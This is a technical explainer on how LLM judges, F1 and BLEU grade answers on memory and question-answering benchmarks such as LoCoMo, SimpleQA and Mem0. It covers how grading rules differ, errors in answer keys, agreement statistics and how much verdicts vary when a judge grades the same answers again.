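The choice of rule can change whether an answer is marked correct. The table shows how four answers to the Hawaii question from the Mem0 prompt would be graded under the wording of each rule. For Memora, suppose there are two presence criteria, that the gift was a necklace and that it was made of shell. Suppose also that there is one forgetting criterion, because the user once mentioned buying a surfboard but later corrected this.

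| Answer | Mem0 | LongMemEval | SimpleQA | Memora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A necklace | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | 0.50 |
| I think it was a shell necklace, but I'm not sure | Correct | Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| A shell necklace and a surfboard | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | 0.67 |
| I don't know | Wrong | Wrong | Not attempted | 0.00 |
| **Score** | **75%** | **50%** | **25%** | **54%** |

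The same four answers score from 25% to 75% depending on the rule, even if every judge follows its rule perfectly. Mem0's rule measures how often a system says something close to the reference. LongMemEval's measures how often the answer contains the full reference, and SimpleQA's measures how often it does so without adding anything that conflicts with the reference. All three are worth knowing. For someone trying to remember a present, "a necklace" may be good enough, but an answer that mentions a surfboard they never bought could confuse them.

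In practice, judges don't always return the verdicts in the table. Haas and colleagues looked for answers that confuse the SimpleQA judge by having it grade each one ten times, at a setting that makes its replies much more random than usual. They then read the answers on which it disagreed with itself most, and found four recurring kinds:

- correct answers with extra information, or with a correction to the question
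- numbers that are roughly right, such as 180 stars per hour when the reference is 200
- claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find
- partial refusals, where the answer hedges or pushes back on the question

These resemble the cases where the written rules differ. The judge had trouble with them even though its prompt was much more detailed than Mem0's.

### What the judge inherits from the answer key

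A judge that follows its instructions measures agreement with the reference, so if the reference is wrong, the judge rejects correct answers and accepts answers that repeat the mistake. If a question has two right answers and the reference lists only one, the judge rejects the other. SimpleQA had such a question about when an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which was there in both 2014 and 2015.

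Wei and colleagues checked how common such problems were by having another person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge rejected 56 of the answers, and the team read all 56:

| Reason for the rejection | Answers |
|---|---|
| Problem with the question or reference | 28 |
| Mistake by the judge | 15 |
| Mistake by the person answering | 13 |

Half of the rejections were caused by problems in the benchmark, and fewer than a quarter were the person's fault. Problems in the answer key would explain a smaller share of a weaker system's rejections, because that system would make more mistakes of its own, but the share will grow as systems improve. The check covered only rejected answers, so it couldn't find wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

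Cleaning up a benchmark's questions and reference answers can raise a system's score without any change to the system. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 SimpleQA questions, mostly because they were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. They also corrected some reference answers and gave numerical ones an acceptable range. For example, any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022 now counts as correct. Over these steps, the F1-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4. Adding the ranges, which involved removing no questions, accounted for 1.9 of the 4.4 points.

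LoCoMo's answer key also has errors, as the Penfield Labs audit found. Every system is scored against the same key, but the errors can still skew comparisons because one system may match the key's wrong answers more often than another.

A judge can also depart from the answer key when the key conflicts with what the model learned in training, as in the earlier example about Pluto. *Judging Against the Reference* calls such errors "knowledge-driven failures". They should be less common on LoCoMo than on a test of general knowledge, since a judge is unlikely to have learned in training when Caroline went to her support group.

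## Which of the three agrees best with human graders?

On single answers, a capable judge model agrees with human graders much better than F1 does, and F1 does better than BLEU. The differences shrink when the goal is only to rank whole systems. In two of the studies below, though, one weak judge agreed with humans less often than a program that accepted every answer would have.

### Four measures of agreement

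Researchers check a metric by having people grade a sample of answers and comparing those grades with the metric's scores. The simplest comparison is percentage agreement, the share of answers that the judge and the human label the same way. This percentage is misleading when most answers are right. If 90% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with humans 90% of the time, even though it never catches a wrong one.

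Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the figure to expect if the judge accepted the same share of answers but picked them at random. For the judge that accepts everything, it is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A perfect judge has a kappa of 1. The table compares three invented judges on the same 100 answers, of which humans accept 90:

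| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.00 |
| Strict | 82 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 90% | 0.56 |
| Accurate | 88 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 96% | 0.78 |

Kappa also depends on what share of the answers are right. A judge that correctly labels 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers has a kappa of 0.90 if half the answers are right, but 0.76 if 90% are. Kappas from different datasets are therefore only roughly comparable. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem by measuring the judge's accuracy on right answers and wrong answers separately, and they are used later to correct judged scores.

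Kappa compares labels, but F1 is a graded score, so many studies use a correlation instead. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the metric's scores and the human scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's does the same for their ranks. If both sets are right-or-wrong labels, Pearson's correlation equals the Matthews correlation coefficient, and it also equals kappa when the judge and the humans accept the same share of answers.

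Researchers can correlate a metric's scores with human grades over single answers or over whole systems, using each system's average score. Some use Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as humans, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means the metric put three quarters of the pairs in the same order as humans.

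### Evidence from 2021 to 2023

Researchers had evidence against word overlap before they had good judge models. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, took pairs of answers to the same question, with human labels for whether the two were equivalent, roughly similar or different. Where the two answers shared at least one word, the Pearson correlations with the human labels were:

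| Dataset | Pairs that share words | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 376 of 942 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| GermanQuAD | 288 of 425 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| NQ-open | 540 of 3,658 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

F1's results on SQuAD and GermanQuAD are better than they look, because the paper's human baseline reached only 0.68 and 0.57, respectively. But both answers in each pair in those datasets came from human annotators. Only NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, paired reference answers with answers from systems, and F1 did worst there. F1 and BLEU gave 0 to every pair that shared no words, so they could not separate the equivalent ones from the rest. Such pairs made up 85% of NQ-open.

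Two years later, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how much lexical scoring underrated real systems. They collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems to 301 NQ-open questions. Two authors graded each answer, using a search engine and without knowing which answers came from the answer key. A third person settled the 13.6% of cases where they disagreed.

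Exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference after normalising, scored the systems an average of 24 points lower than human graders did. With no examples in the prompt, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat-style model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human grading. The humans accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected, and over half of these meant the same as the reference. Some were different forms of a name, like "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Others put the reference inside a sentence, like "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". F1 would have given many of these answers partial credit, so the figures are stronger evidence that exact match is harsh than that F1 is.

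Model judges in 2023 also had trouble with long answers. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) graded five systems' answers to about 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, the dataset behind NQ-open, and compared their grades with those from a GPT-3.5 judge and from lexical matching. Lexical matching meant exact match for FiD, a system that gives very short answers, and finding a reference answer anywhere in the reply for the chatbots.

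| System | Right answers, by human grading | Agreement of GPT-3.5 judge | Agreement of lexical matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 68.9% | 93.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| ChatGPT | 73.0% | 82.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Bing Chat | 79.9% | 69.5% | 82.3% |

Two human graders agreed on about 96% of answers, whichever system wrote them. The judge came close to that only on FiD's answers. On Bing Chat's long replies, it agreed with humans 69.5% of the time, below the 79.9% baseline of accepting every reply. Lexical matching agreed with humans on 82.3% of those replies, barely above that baseline.

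The results for model judges are mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 is far weaker than the models that grade answers now. The results for lexical metrics are less dated because the formulas haven't changed.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared judges with F1 on four reading-comprehension datasets whose answers are mostly names, numbers and places. Eight models answered 161 questions each, and one of two authors labelled each of the 1,288 answers as correct or incorrect. The table gives the Pearson correlations with these labels, averaged over the eight models:

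| Evaluator | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge: Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.847 |
| Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.750 |
| Judge: Mistral 7B | 0.653 |
| F1 | 0.404 |
| Exact match | 0.220 |

For comparison with yes-or-no labels, an answer counted as correct if its F1 reached 0.5. Other cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.8 gave a correlation with human grades of at most 0.451. A cut-off discards some of the information in F1, so the original F1 score might have done somewhat better, but it would have needed a much higher correlation to match even the weakest model judge. F1's correlation also depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. It was 0.628 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.244 for Mixtral 8x7B.

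The Qwen judge agreed well with human graders on numbers (0.899) but poorly on job titles (0.352). Many job questions have several right answers, and people and judges treat extra or missing answers differently. In one case the reference was "actor" and the system answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". The judge accepted this answer, but the human did not. LoCoMo's questions about hobbies and activities have the same problem. On dates, which matter even more for LoCoMo, the judge agreed with the humans perfectly, but there were only 16 answers.

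In the main experiment, the judges could also read the passage that contained the answer. When Ho and colleagues left the passage out, Qwen's correlation with human graders rose from 0.847 to 0.909. This is reassuring for benchmarks like LoCoMo, where the judge doesn't read the conversation. But Ho and colleagues had already removed questions whose reference answer was wrong, so the result applies only to questions with correct reference answers.

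The advantage of judges extends beyond English. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. Five native speakers rated 400 answers from four models on a scale from 1 to 5. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the Spearman correlation with the average human rating was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for F1 and 0.37 for exact match. A small judge, Gemma 3 4B, reached only 0.57, not far above F1, while the 12B and 27B versions were both at about 0.80.

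The figure of 0.86 probably overstates the judge's agreement with human graders a little. The team repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to raise its correlation with the human ratings, and a prompt that fits one set of ratings may fit new ones less well.

In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) measured agreement with human graders over systems and single answers. Their questions ask about local facts from Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and some refer to a photograph. Two native speakers graded each answer, which counted as correct only if both accepted it. The study includes BLEU and two similar measures, ROUGE-L and chrF (which compares short runs of characters), but not token F1. The model judge was Llama 3.3 70B.

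| Metric | Systems, text | Systems, images | Single answers, text | Single answers, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.73 | 0.67 | not given | not given |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Judge | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

On text questions, the lexical metrics ranked systems nearly as well as the judge did, but they were much worse at grading individual answers. Libovický and colleagues think overlap works unusually well here because so many answers contain names, which are hard to paraphrase. LoCoMo also has many such answers, so F1 may do better on it than on questions that call for an explanation.

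BLEU came last among the lexical metrics at ranking systems on text questions, as it did in the 2021 study. This is weaker evidence about BLEU-1, because plain "BLEU" usually means BLEU-4. BLEU-1 mostly rises and falls with F1, so its agreement with human graders should be closer to F1's.

The same study shows why percentage agreement can mislead. Based on its published counts, the judge agreed with the humans on about 91% of text answers and 96% of image answers, but kappa is nearly the same for both, at about 0.80 for text and 0.81 for images. The systems got only about 12% of the image questions right, so a judge could have reached 88% agreement on them by rejecting every answer.

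The same caution applies to the agreement figures that He and colleagues give in *Memory Tax*, 95.1% on LongMemEval and 97.3% on MINT-Eval, a benchmark with much harder questions. They don't report kappa, which depends on how many of the labelled answers were right. If the humans and the judge both accepted 75% of the answers on LongMemEval, in line with many of the systems' scores there, kappa would be about 0.87. If both accepted 25% on MINT-Eval, it would be about 0.93. Both values would be excellent. But if 95% of the labelled LongMemEval answers were right, a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the humans about as often.

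For LoCoMo itself, the direct evidence is *REMem*'s comparison on 100 answers, which also favoured the judge.

### How a metric can rank systems well and still misjudge answers

Averaging explains most of the difference between the two kinds of correlation. Suppose that a system gets a share p of the questions right, that its right answers have an average F1 of a, and that its wrong answers have an average F1 of b. Then:

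average F1 = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose right answers have an average F1 of 0.50 and wrong answers have an average of 0.20. A system with 60% right answers then has an average F1 of 0.38, and one with 70% has 0.41. F1 ranks the two systems correctly, even though many right answers may score lower than many wrong ones. Those errors affect both systems equally and largely cancel out over hundreds of questions.

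The cancelling depends on a and b being the same for both systems. If the better system writes slightly longer answers, so that a falls from 0.50 to 0.45, its average F1 drops to 0.375, below the other system's. Its ten-point lead in accuracy had added only three points of F1, so a small difference in style was enough to reverse the order.

The 12 systems that Kamalloo and colleagues tested show the same thing happening in practice. Ten of them find passages on Wikipedia and take or compose a short answer from them. The other two are InstructGPT with and without examples in its prompt, which answers from what it learned in training. Over all 12 systems, F1 had a Kendall's tau of 0.37 with the human ranking. The figures without InstructGPT are calculated here from the published scores:

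| Metric | All 12 systems | Without InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.37 | about 0.85 |
| Judge | 0.75 | about 0.92 |

Among systems with a similar style, F1 agreed with human graders almost as well as the judge did, but it failed on the two systems that wrote differently. Human graders ranked InstructGPT with examples first of all 12 systems, but its F1 score was the second lowest.

The judge also misranked InstructGPT, but in the other direction. It put the version without examples first, scoring it 77.1% where the humans gave it 71.4%. This version tended to write long answers with extra information, some of it invented. The humans rejected 86 of its answers, 47 of which contained unsupported claims. The judge, which was InstructGPT itself, accepted 30 of those 47, while GPT-4, a better judge, accepted only 9.

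Long answers can make F1 almost useless as a test of correctness. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) had five models answer 600 questions with no length limit, and had people label all 3,000 answers. F1 agreed with the human labels on 28.5% of answers, with a Matthews correlation of 0.07. The published figures imply that people marked about 73% of the answers correct, and that F1 marked only about 2% of those correct. A GPT-4o judge agreed with the human labels on 83.6% of answers, with a correlation of 0.64.

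The other judge, Llama 3.1 8B, shows again why agreement should be read alongside a second measure. It agreed with the humans on 56% of answers, nearly twice as many as F1, but its correlation with them was 0.004, so its verdicts gave practically no information about which answers were right.

Lexical metrics also ranked systems less reliably on questions about images in *CUS-QA*, where chrF's correlation over systems fell from 0.87 to 0.55. The formula suggests one reason. When a system gets only 12% of questions right, partial matches in wrong answers would supply about three quarters of its average score, using the values of a and b above. The metric then mostly compares how the systems word their mistakes. If so, the drop came from the difficulty of the questions rather than the images, and the same thing could happen on any benchmark where systems score very low.

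High correlations across systems can also come from easy comparisons. On the text questions in *CUS-QA*, the best human-graded model often led the others by 15 to 20 points, a gap that even a crude metric should detect. The study also compared only a handful of models at a time. With five systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers Spearman's correlation only from 1 to 0.9. These high correlations therefore don't show that a metric can separate systems as close as Mem++ and Nemori, which were two points apart on judged accuracy.

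### Weaknesses in the validations

Many of the human samples are small. If a judge agrees with people on 95 of 100 answers, its true agreement rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. Having several systems answer the same questions makes a sample look larger than it is. The 1,288 answers that Ho and colleagues labelled concern only 161 questions, and an ambiguous question is ambiguous for all eight models.

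Easy items also raise agreement. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 60 combinations of judge model, prompt and reasoning effort grade the same 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of them. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but it was measured against labels that mostly came from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the combinations agreed on an answer, the majority verdict became its label, and people labeled only the remaining 47 answers. A mistake made by nearly all the judges would therefore be counted as correct.

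Independent human labels don't fully solve this, because the graders usually see the same reference answer as the judge. Wang and colleagues kept some references that were factually wrong and graded the systems' answers against them. The *CUS-QA* graders also decided whether each answer was correct given the reference. High agreement in such studies shows that a judge applies the answer key as a person would, not that the key is right. The graders in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues could catch mistakes in the key because they searched for evidence and didn't know which answer was the reference.

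Ho and colleagues started with 200 questions and dropped 39 because the reference answer was wrong. Their correlations therefore show how well judges agree with human graders when the reference answers are correct, but the published benchmark scores include the faulty questions.

A validation also covers only the judge and prompt tested. The good results for Qwen 2.5 72B don't carry over to GPT-4o-mini with Mem0's instruction to grade generously, and many papers give no results for their own combination. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation, published from 2020 to 2025. It reports that fewer than 8% of papers validated a judge against humans. This appears to be a share of all the papers, including the many from before judges were common, although Vaugrante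 and Hagendorff cite it as a share of the papers that used a judge. In 2025, 46% of papers used a judge and 16% validated one, which would be about a third of those that used one.

Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (*Never Truly Out of Fashion*, 2026) searched a larger collection of papers for keywords and got a higher figure. Of the papers with a judge, 61.4% also reported a human evaluation, and 86.2% of those mentioned validating the judge or checking its output by hand. That comes to 53% of the papers with a judge, though a mention of manual checking can be much weaker evidence than a measured correlation.

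## How much does the score change when the same judge grades again?

When the same judge grades the same LoCoMo answers again, judged accuracy usually moves by a few tenths of a point. Individual verdicts are less stable. In one experiment with four judges, two runs gave different verdicts on 0.13% to 9.7% of comparisons, even with the judges' randomness set to zero. Most of these changes cancel out in an average over 1,540 questions, but they can still reverse the order of two nearly tied systems.

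### What a repeated run repeats

A memory system's LoCoMo score comes from three steps, and language models usually take part in all of them. The system builds a memory store from the conversation, it answers the questions, and the judge grades the answers. A paper that reports several runs may have repeated one, two or all three steps:

| Steps repeated | What can change between runs | Can F1 and BLEU-1 change? |
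|---|---|---|
| Grading | The verdicts | No |
| Answering and grading | The answers as well | Yes |
| Building the memory, answering and grading | The stored facts as well | Yes |

Only the first row measures rerun noise. The second can also include a lot of variation in how the answers are worded. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026), five models answered 100 medical questions ten times each at a low-randomness setting. Depending on the model and dataset, 76% to 99% of the answers to a question were worded differently from one another, though their meaning stayed much the same.

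It isn't obvious which steps lie behind Mem0's ±. Chhikara and colleagues report "10 independent runs for each method on the entire dataset" and give the randomness of the judge's evaluations as the reason. The reason suggests that they repeated only the grading, while "runs for each method" could cover all three steps. The numbers in the paper favour grading alone:

- F1 and BLEU-1 have no ±, although new answers would have changed both from run to run.
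- The baseline that reads the whole conversation has no memory store to rebuild, yet its overall ± of 0.19 is larger than Mem0's 0.15.
- On the category with 96 questions, Mem0 scored 51.15 ± 0.31. That is exactly the result if the judge accepted 49 answers in nine runs and 50 in the tenth. The rerun of A-Mem, at 18.85 ± 0.31, fits 18 accepted answers in nine runs and 19 in the other.

Rebuilding the memory and generating new answers would probably have changed these counts more. Mem0's ± is therefore best read as the variation from regrading alone, excluding any variation from those two steps.

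### Why verdicts change at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so the same input should give the same output. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that services that run models for customers still return varying outputs at this setting.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

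The order of the sums changes because a server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the work. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the Thinking Machines post's main finding that server load, and therefore batch size, varies unpredictably. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. This rarely matters, but if CORRECT and WRONG are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change the grade.

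*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can each noticeably change a model's responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early word can change the rest of the reasoning. A judge prompted to write an explanation before its label, as in Mem0, may have the same problem to a smaller degree.

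Two other causes are plausible but hard to confirm from outside the provider. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token to a few of their sub-networks. If each sub-network can process only a limited number of tokens at once, the other requests in the batch can affect where a token goes. Providers may also spread requests over different generations of hardware. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) treats both causes as hypotheses, because its experiments measure how often verdicts change but not why.

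A new version of the judge model can shift many verdicts in the same direction, so the changes don't cancel out. Researchers can avoid this by "pinning" the judge to one version, but the provider may withdraw that version. Google's cloud platform withdrew an older version of Gemini Pro during Ayyagari's study.

Setting the temperature to zero isn't always possible either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) ran all its language-model judges at zero except GPT-5.6 Luna, which only runs at 1.

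### How often individual verdicts change

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on three benchmarks, using fixed answers from ten models. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge decides whether a model's answer is better than a baseline answer. Each run had 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). On MT-Bench, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10.

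The flip rate here is the chance that two runs of the same judge disagree on an item, averaged over all items. For MT-Bench, two runs disagree if they differ on which of two models answered a question better, or on whether the models tied.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
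| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

The changes were concentrated in a minority of items. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. That disagreement rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge, so the judges differed mainly in how many items got inconsistent verdicts.

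The 40% also depends on the number of runs. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 is equally likely for an unstable item, two runs picked at random from its ten disagree 41% of the time on average. With five runs and equally likely splits, they disagree 50% of the time. This measure therefore isn't comparable between studies with different numbers of runs.

Haiku's real flip rates may be higher than reported, because Ayyagari did not stop the platform from returning stored replies to repeated requests. If the platform did this more often for some of the four judges than for others, that could explain part of the 40-fold difference between them. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, and a larger one might have made its verdicts either more or less stable.

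The choice of items also matters. In a pilot with 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku's flip rate was 2.9%, more than 20 times its rate in the main experiment. The pilot compared answers from two closely related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, whereas the main experiment compared each model with an old version of GPT-4. The pilot also extracted verdicts from free text, while the main experiment required a fixed format. Either difference could have contributed, so the flip rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another.

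*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports higher rates, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. Each judge compared the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate, defined here as the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one, averaged 13.6%. By Ayyagari's definition, it would be between 14% and 24%. Flip rates varied widely between pairs. The median pair had a rate of 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, while the worst reached 56%.

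Several features of the design raised these rates. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, and the high temperature added randomness. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so the judge did not always see the same prompt. In a smaller test at temperature zero, the verdicts still changed, but less often.

Neither study tested grading against a reference answer. A LoCoMo judge compares each answer with a fixed text, and many answers clearly match it or clearly don't, so borderline cases should be rarer.

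Buskila's judge did have reference answers. It was gpt-oss:20b, a model that runs on a local computer, and it scored medical answers from 0 to 1 at a temperature of 0.2. Buskila had it grade a small sample five times and calculated the test-retest reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers and not from regrading:

| Dataset | Answers regraded | Typical standard deviation of one answer's score | Test-retest reliability |
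|---|---|---|---|
| MedQuAD | 22 | 0.064 | 0.94 |
| MedicationQA | 25 | 0.111 | 0.69 |

Reliability depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as how much their scores change on regrading, so a reliability of 0.69 doesn't mean that 31% of the scores were wrong. Calculating back from the table, we find that the MedicationQA answers seem to have differed less than the MedQuAD answers. If they had differed as much, the same regrading noise would have given a reliability of roughly 0.84. Both figures are rough because there were so few answers.

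### How the changes average out

Suppose that the judge accepts the answer to question i with probability p_i each time it grades. If the changes on different questions are independent, the standard deviation of judged accuracy over n questions is:

standard deviation = √(sum of p_i(1 − p_i)) / n

An answer contributes nothing to the sum if the judge always accepts or always rejects it, and contributes the maximum, 0.25, if the judge accepts it half the time.

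We can apply this formula to Mem0's overall score of 66.88 ± 0.15. On 1,540 questions, 0.15 points is about 2.3 answers, which is about 5.3 when squared. Dividing by 0.25 gives 21, so we would see this ± if the verdicts on 21 questions were coin tosses and the other 1,519 never changed. We would also see it if about 59 questions got their usual verdict nine times out of ten and the rest never changed.

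Two runs disagree on a question with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). If f is the average of this over all questions, which is the flip rate as Ayyagari defines it, the formula becomes:

standard deviation = √(f / 2n)

For Mem0, f is about 0.7%, closer to Haiku's flip rate than to the other three judges' rates. The table shows the standard deviation, in points, for different flip rates and numbers of questions. The three columns correspond to the number of questions in LoCoMo's smallest category, in LongMemEval and in all of LoCoMo.

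| Flip rate | 96 questions | 500 questions | 1,540 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.7% | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 1.61 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 2.28 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

If a judge changes its verdict on one item in ten when it grades again, its score on the whole of LoCoMo has a standard deviation of only 0.57 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of one run. With Mem0's ±0.15, two runs on the same answers would usually be within about 0.4 points of each other.

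*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times at temperature zero. The standard deviation of a single item's score was typically 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging over all items again made the score much steadier, with 95% confidence intervals between 0.9 and 2.1 points wide. Those widths were still about as large as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking.

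In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges contradict themselves when two answers swap places. They ran two of the judges ten times each on 650 questions, and the standard deviation of this rate was less than 0.3 points for both.

### Where LoCoMo verdicts are least stable

Mem0's table gives a ± for every category, so the flip rate can be worked out for each one. These figures are averages over the six systems with judged scores, and the descriptions follow the question counts instead of the paper's category names:

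| Type of question | Questions | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several facts | 282 | 1.5% |
| Time and dates | 321 | 0.9% |
| Single facts | 841 | 0.5% |
| Open-domain | 96 | 0.5% |

Verdicts changed about three times as often on questions that combine several facts as on single-fact questions. One likely reason is that answers to multi-fact questions are more often partly right, and Mem0's prompt leaves the judge to decide how complete an answer must be to count as correct. A stricter rule for incomplete answers might make verdicts change less between runs and make the score easier to interpret.

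The noise can also be larger than the paper's ± suggests. Mem0's *memory evaluation*, a page in its current documentation, gives a confidence interval of ±1 point because of judge inconsistency. The page doesn't state the confidence level, but if it is the usual 95%, the standard deviation is about 0.5 points. That would require a flip rate of about 8% on LoCoMo but less than 3% on LongMemEval. The documentation applies the same margin to several benchmarks and lets users choose the judge, so ±1 may be a cautious round number.

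### How many times to run the judge

Averaging over R runs divides the standard deviation by √R. The ±0.15 printed for Mem0 is the standard deviation of a single run, so the average of its ten runs has a standard error of about 0.05 points. The other nine runs only reduced an uncertainty that was already small.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for any published result. That makes sense when nobody has measured the judge's stability, but regrading a sample of the answers can give a first indication with far fewer judge calls. Rao and Callison-Burch sent a random 10% of their submissions (106) to the judges again as a baseline for run-to-run changes. On LoCoMo, 10% would be 154 answers. We would expect about one verdict to change if the flip rate is 0.7% and about eight if it is 5%, which is enough to tell a fairly stable judge from an unstable one.

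More runs are useful when individual verdicts matter, for example when researchers pick out a system's mistakes to study. In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdict needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50 runs. The most unstable questions needed 15. These numbers come from close comparisons at a high temperature, so LoCoMo verdicts should need fewer runs.

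### When small changes alter a ranking

In Ayyagari's experiment, the unstable verdicts hardly affected the broad results. No model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it in any run with any judge. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and the top five on both comparison benchmarks contained the same models every time.

Even a very stable judge can't consistently rank two systems with practically the same score. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini gave Llama 4 Maverick an average win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 39.3%, and their order changed in four of the ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the Arena-Hard top three included different models in more than half of all pairs of runs. Haiku had a flip rate of only 0.13%, but its top five still differed in at least 36% of pairs because the models in fifth and sixth place had almost identical scores.

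Replacing the judge changed the Arena-Hard ranking more than rerunning it did. Ayyagari measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical:

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the same judge | 0.90 to 0.98 on average |
| Gemini and Haiku | 0.87 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 |
| Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 |
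| Haiku and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 |

At a tau of 0.42, the two judges put about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. A length limit cut off roughly 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, which could explain part of this disagreement if judges treat unfinished text differently. On AlpacaEval 2, where answers were rarely cut off, tau between different judges was 0.87 to 0.96.

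The judges also used the rating scale differently. On MT-Bench, Gemini gave the same answers an average rating of 9.58 and Sonnet 4.6 gave them 7.64, a gap that rerunning Gemini alone would not have revealed.

Ayyagari then took 15 pairs of models where one seemed likely to be better, mostly because it was newer, higher in its maker's range or higher on a public leaderboard. Gemini confirmed 12 of the expected orders in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Of the seven that failed:

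- In three, the judges disagreed about which model was better.
- In two, the judges agreed overall, but one of them reversed the order in some runs.
- In two, every judge consistently preferred the model expected to be worse.

In one of the disagreements, only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. The Gemini judge may be biased towards its own answers, but the cut-off answers could also explain this. Ayyagari chose the 15 pairs by hand, so we can't use the share that failed to estimate how many published comparisons would fail.

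### What a small ± leaves out

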